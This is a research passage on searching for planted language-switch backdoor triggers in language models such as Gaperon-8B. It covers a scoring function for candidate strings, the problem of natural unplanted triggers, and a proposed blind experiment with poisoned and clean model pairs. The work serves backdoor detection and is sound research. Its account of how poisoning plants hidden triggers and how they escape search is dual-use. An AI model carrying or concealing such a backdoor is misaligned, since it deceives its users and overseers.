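A tester who suspects a language switch has one large advantage over someone looking for an unknown harmful sentence: the goal is simple to measure. The French-minus-English score that Kulumba and colleagues used could guide a search directly. For a candidate string x,

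S(x) = average over English passages p of [LD(p + x) − LD(p)]

where LD is the French-minus-English score. Kulumba's measurements on Gaperon-8B suggest that S is about 6 for the real French trigger and only about 0.2 for its shuffled tokens.

This removes two of the difficulties that Shen and colleagues described. The tester no longer has to guess the target, and can score the first token instead of a whole sentence. A gradient-based search could then use the model's internal calculations to find promising token changes, test them on many passages, and keep the best. But the string must still work on different passages, and the search will fail if the score stays flat until most of the trigger is in place.

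A more immediate problem is that many strings raise S even though nobody planted them. "Traduction française :" ("French translation:") should raise S substantially in almost any model that knows French, and so should an ordinary French sentence. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) discusses the same problem in film reviews, where the word "magnificent" naturally pushes a classifier towards "positive", and excludes such words from the search. Excluding all French words would be risky here, because "Magnificat" is also a French word and is part of Gaperon's trigger.

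The search may also turn up strings that look like a trigger but aren't. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looked for "natural backdoors", inputs that change a model's output although nobody planted them. Its method found a varied set in CodeBERT, a model for computer code, with an average success rate of 22% on defect detection. Nobody appears to have measured how often unplanted strings switch a model's output language. Until someone does, finding a strange string that produces French is not enough to show that a model has a planted backdoor.

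Comparing a suspect model with a clean version would help, but Gaperon has no clean version. In *What the Model Cannot See*, the real trigger ranked first among 192 candidates on every suspect model, while the same tokens had no unusual effect on the original, unpoisoned models. The scoring was therefore good at confirming a suspected trigger, even though the greedy search could not find one.

No published study appears to have searched Gaperon or Apertus for a trigger without using knowledge of it. The first experiment should take little compute. A researcher could calculate S for each of the three words in Gaperon's French trigger, each pair of those words, and the full trigger, then compare the results with the scores of 100,000 other words and a large sample of random pairs. If one trigger word stands out by itself, a word-by-word search should succeed within minutes or hours. If only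 the full trigger stands out, better search algorithms are unlikely to help, and extracting memorized text becomes the more promising method.

A full test would need new models, because Gaperon's triggers are public and researchers could easily favour Latin words unintentionally. One team could train 20 pairs of models on the same mixture of English, French and German. In each pair, one model would learn a secret trigger, and the other would be trained on the same language changes without the trigger. A second team would receive all 40 models in random order, with a fixed amount of compute, and report any string it believed to be a trigger.

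The score should count both the triggers found and the clean models wrongly flagged. The triggers should vary in length and in the number of poisoned examples, since a method that finds a phrase repeated 25,600 times may miss one repeated 250 times. The team that plants the triggers should also confirm that each one works. Otherwise a search might fail only because there was nothing to find, which is the difficulty with Apertus.
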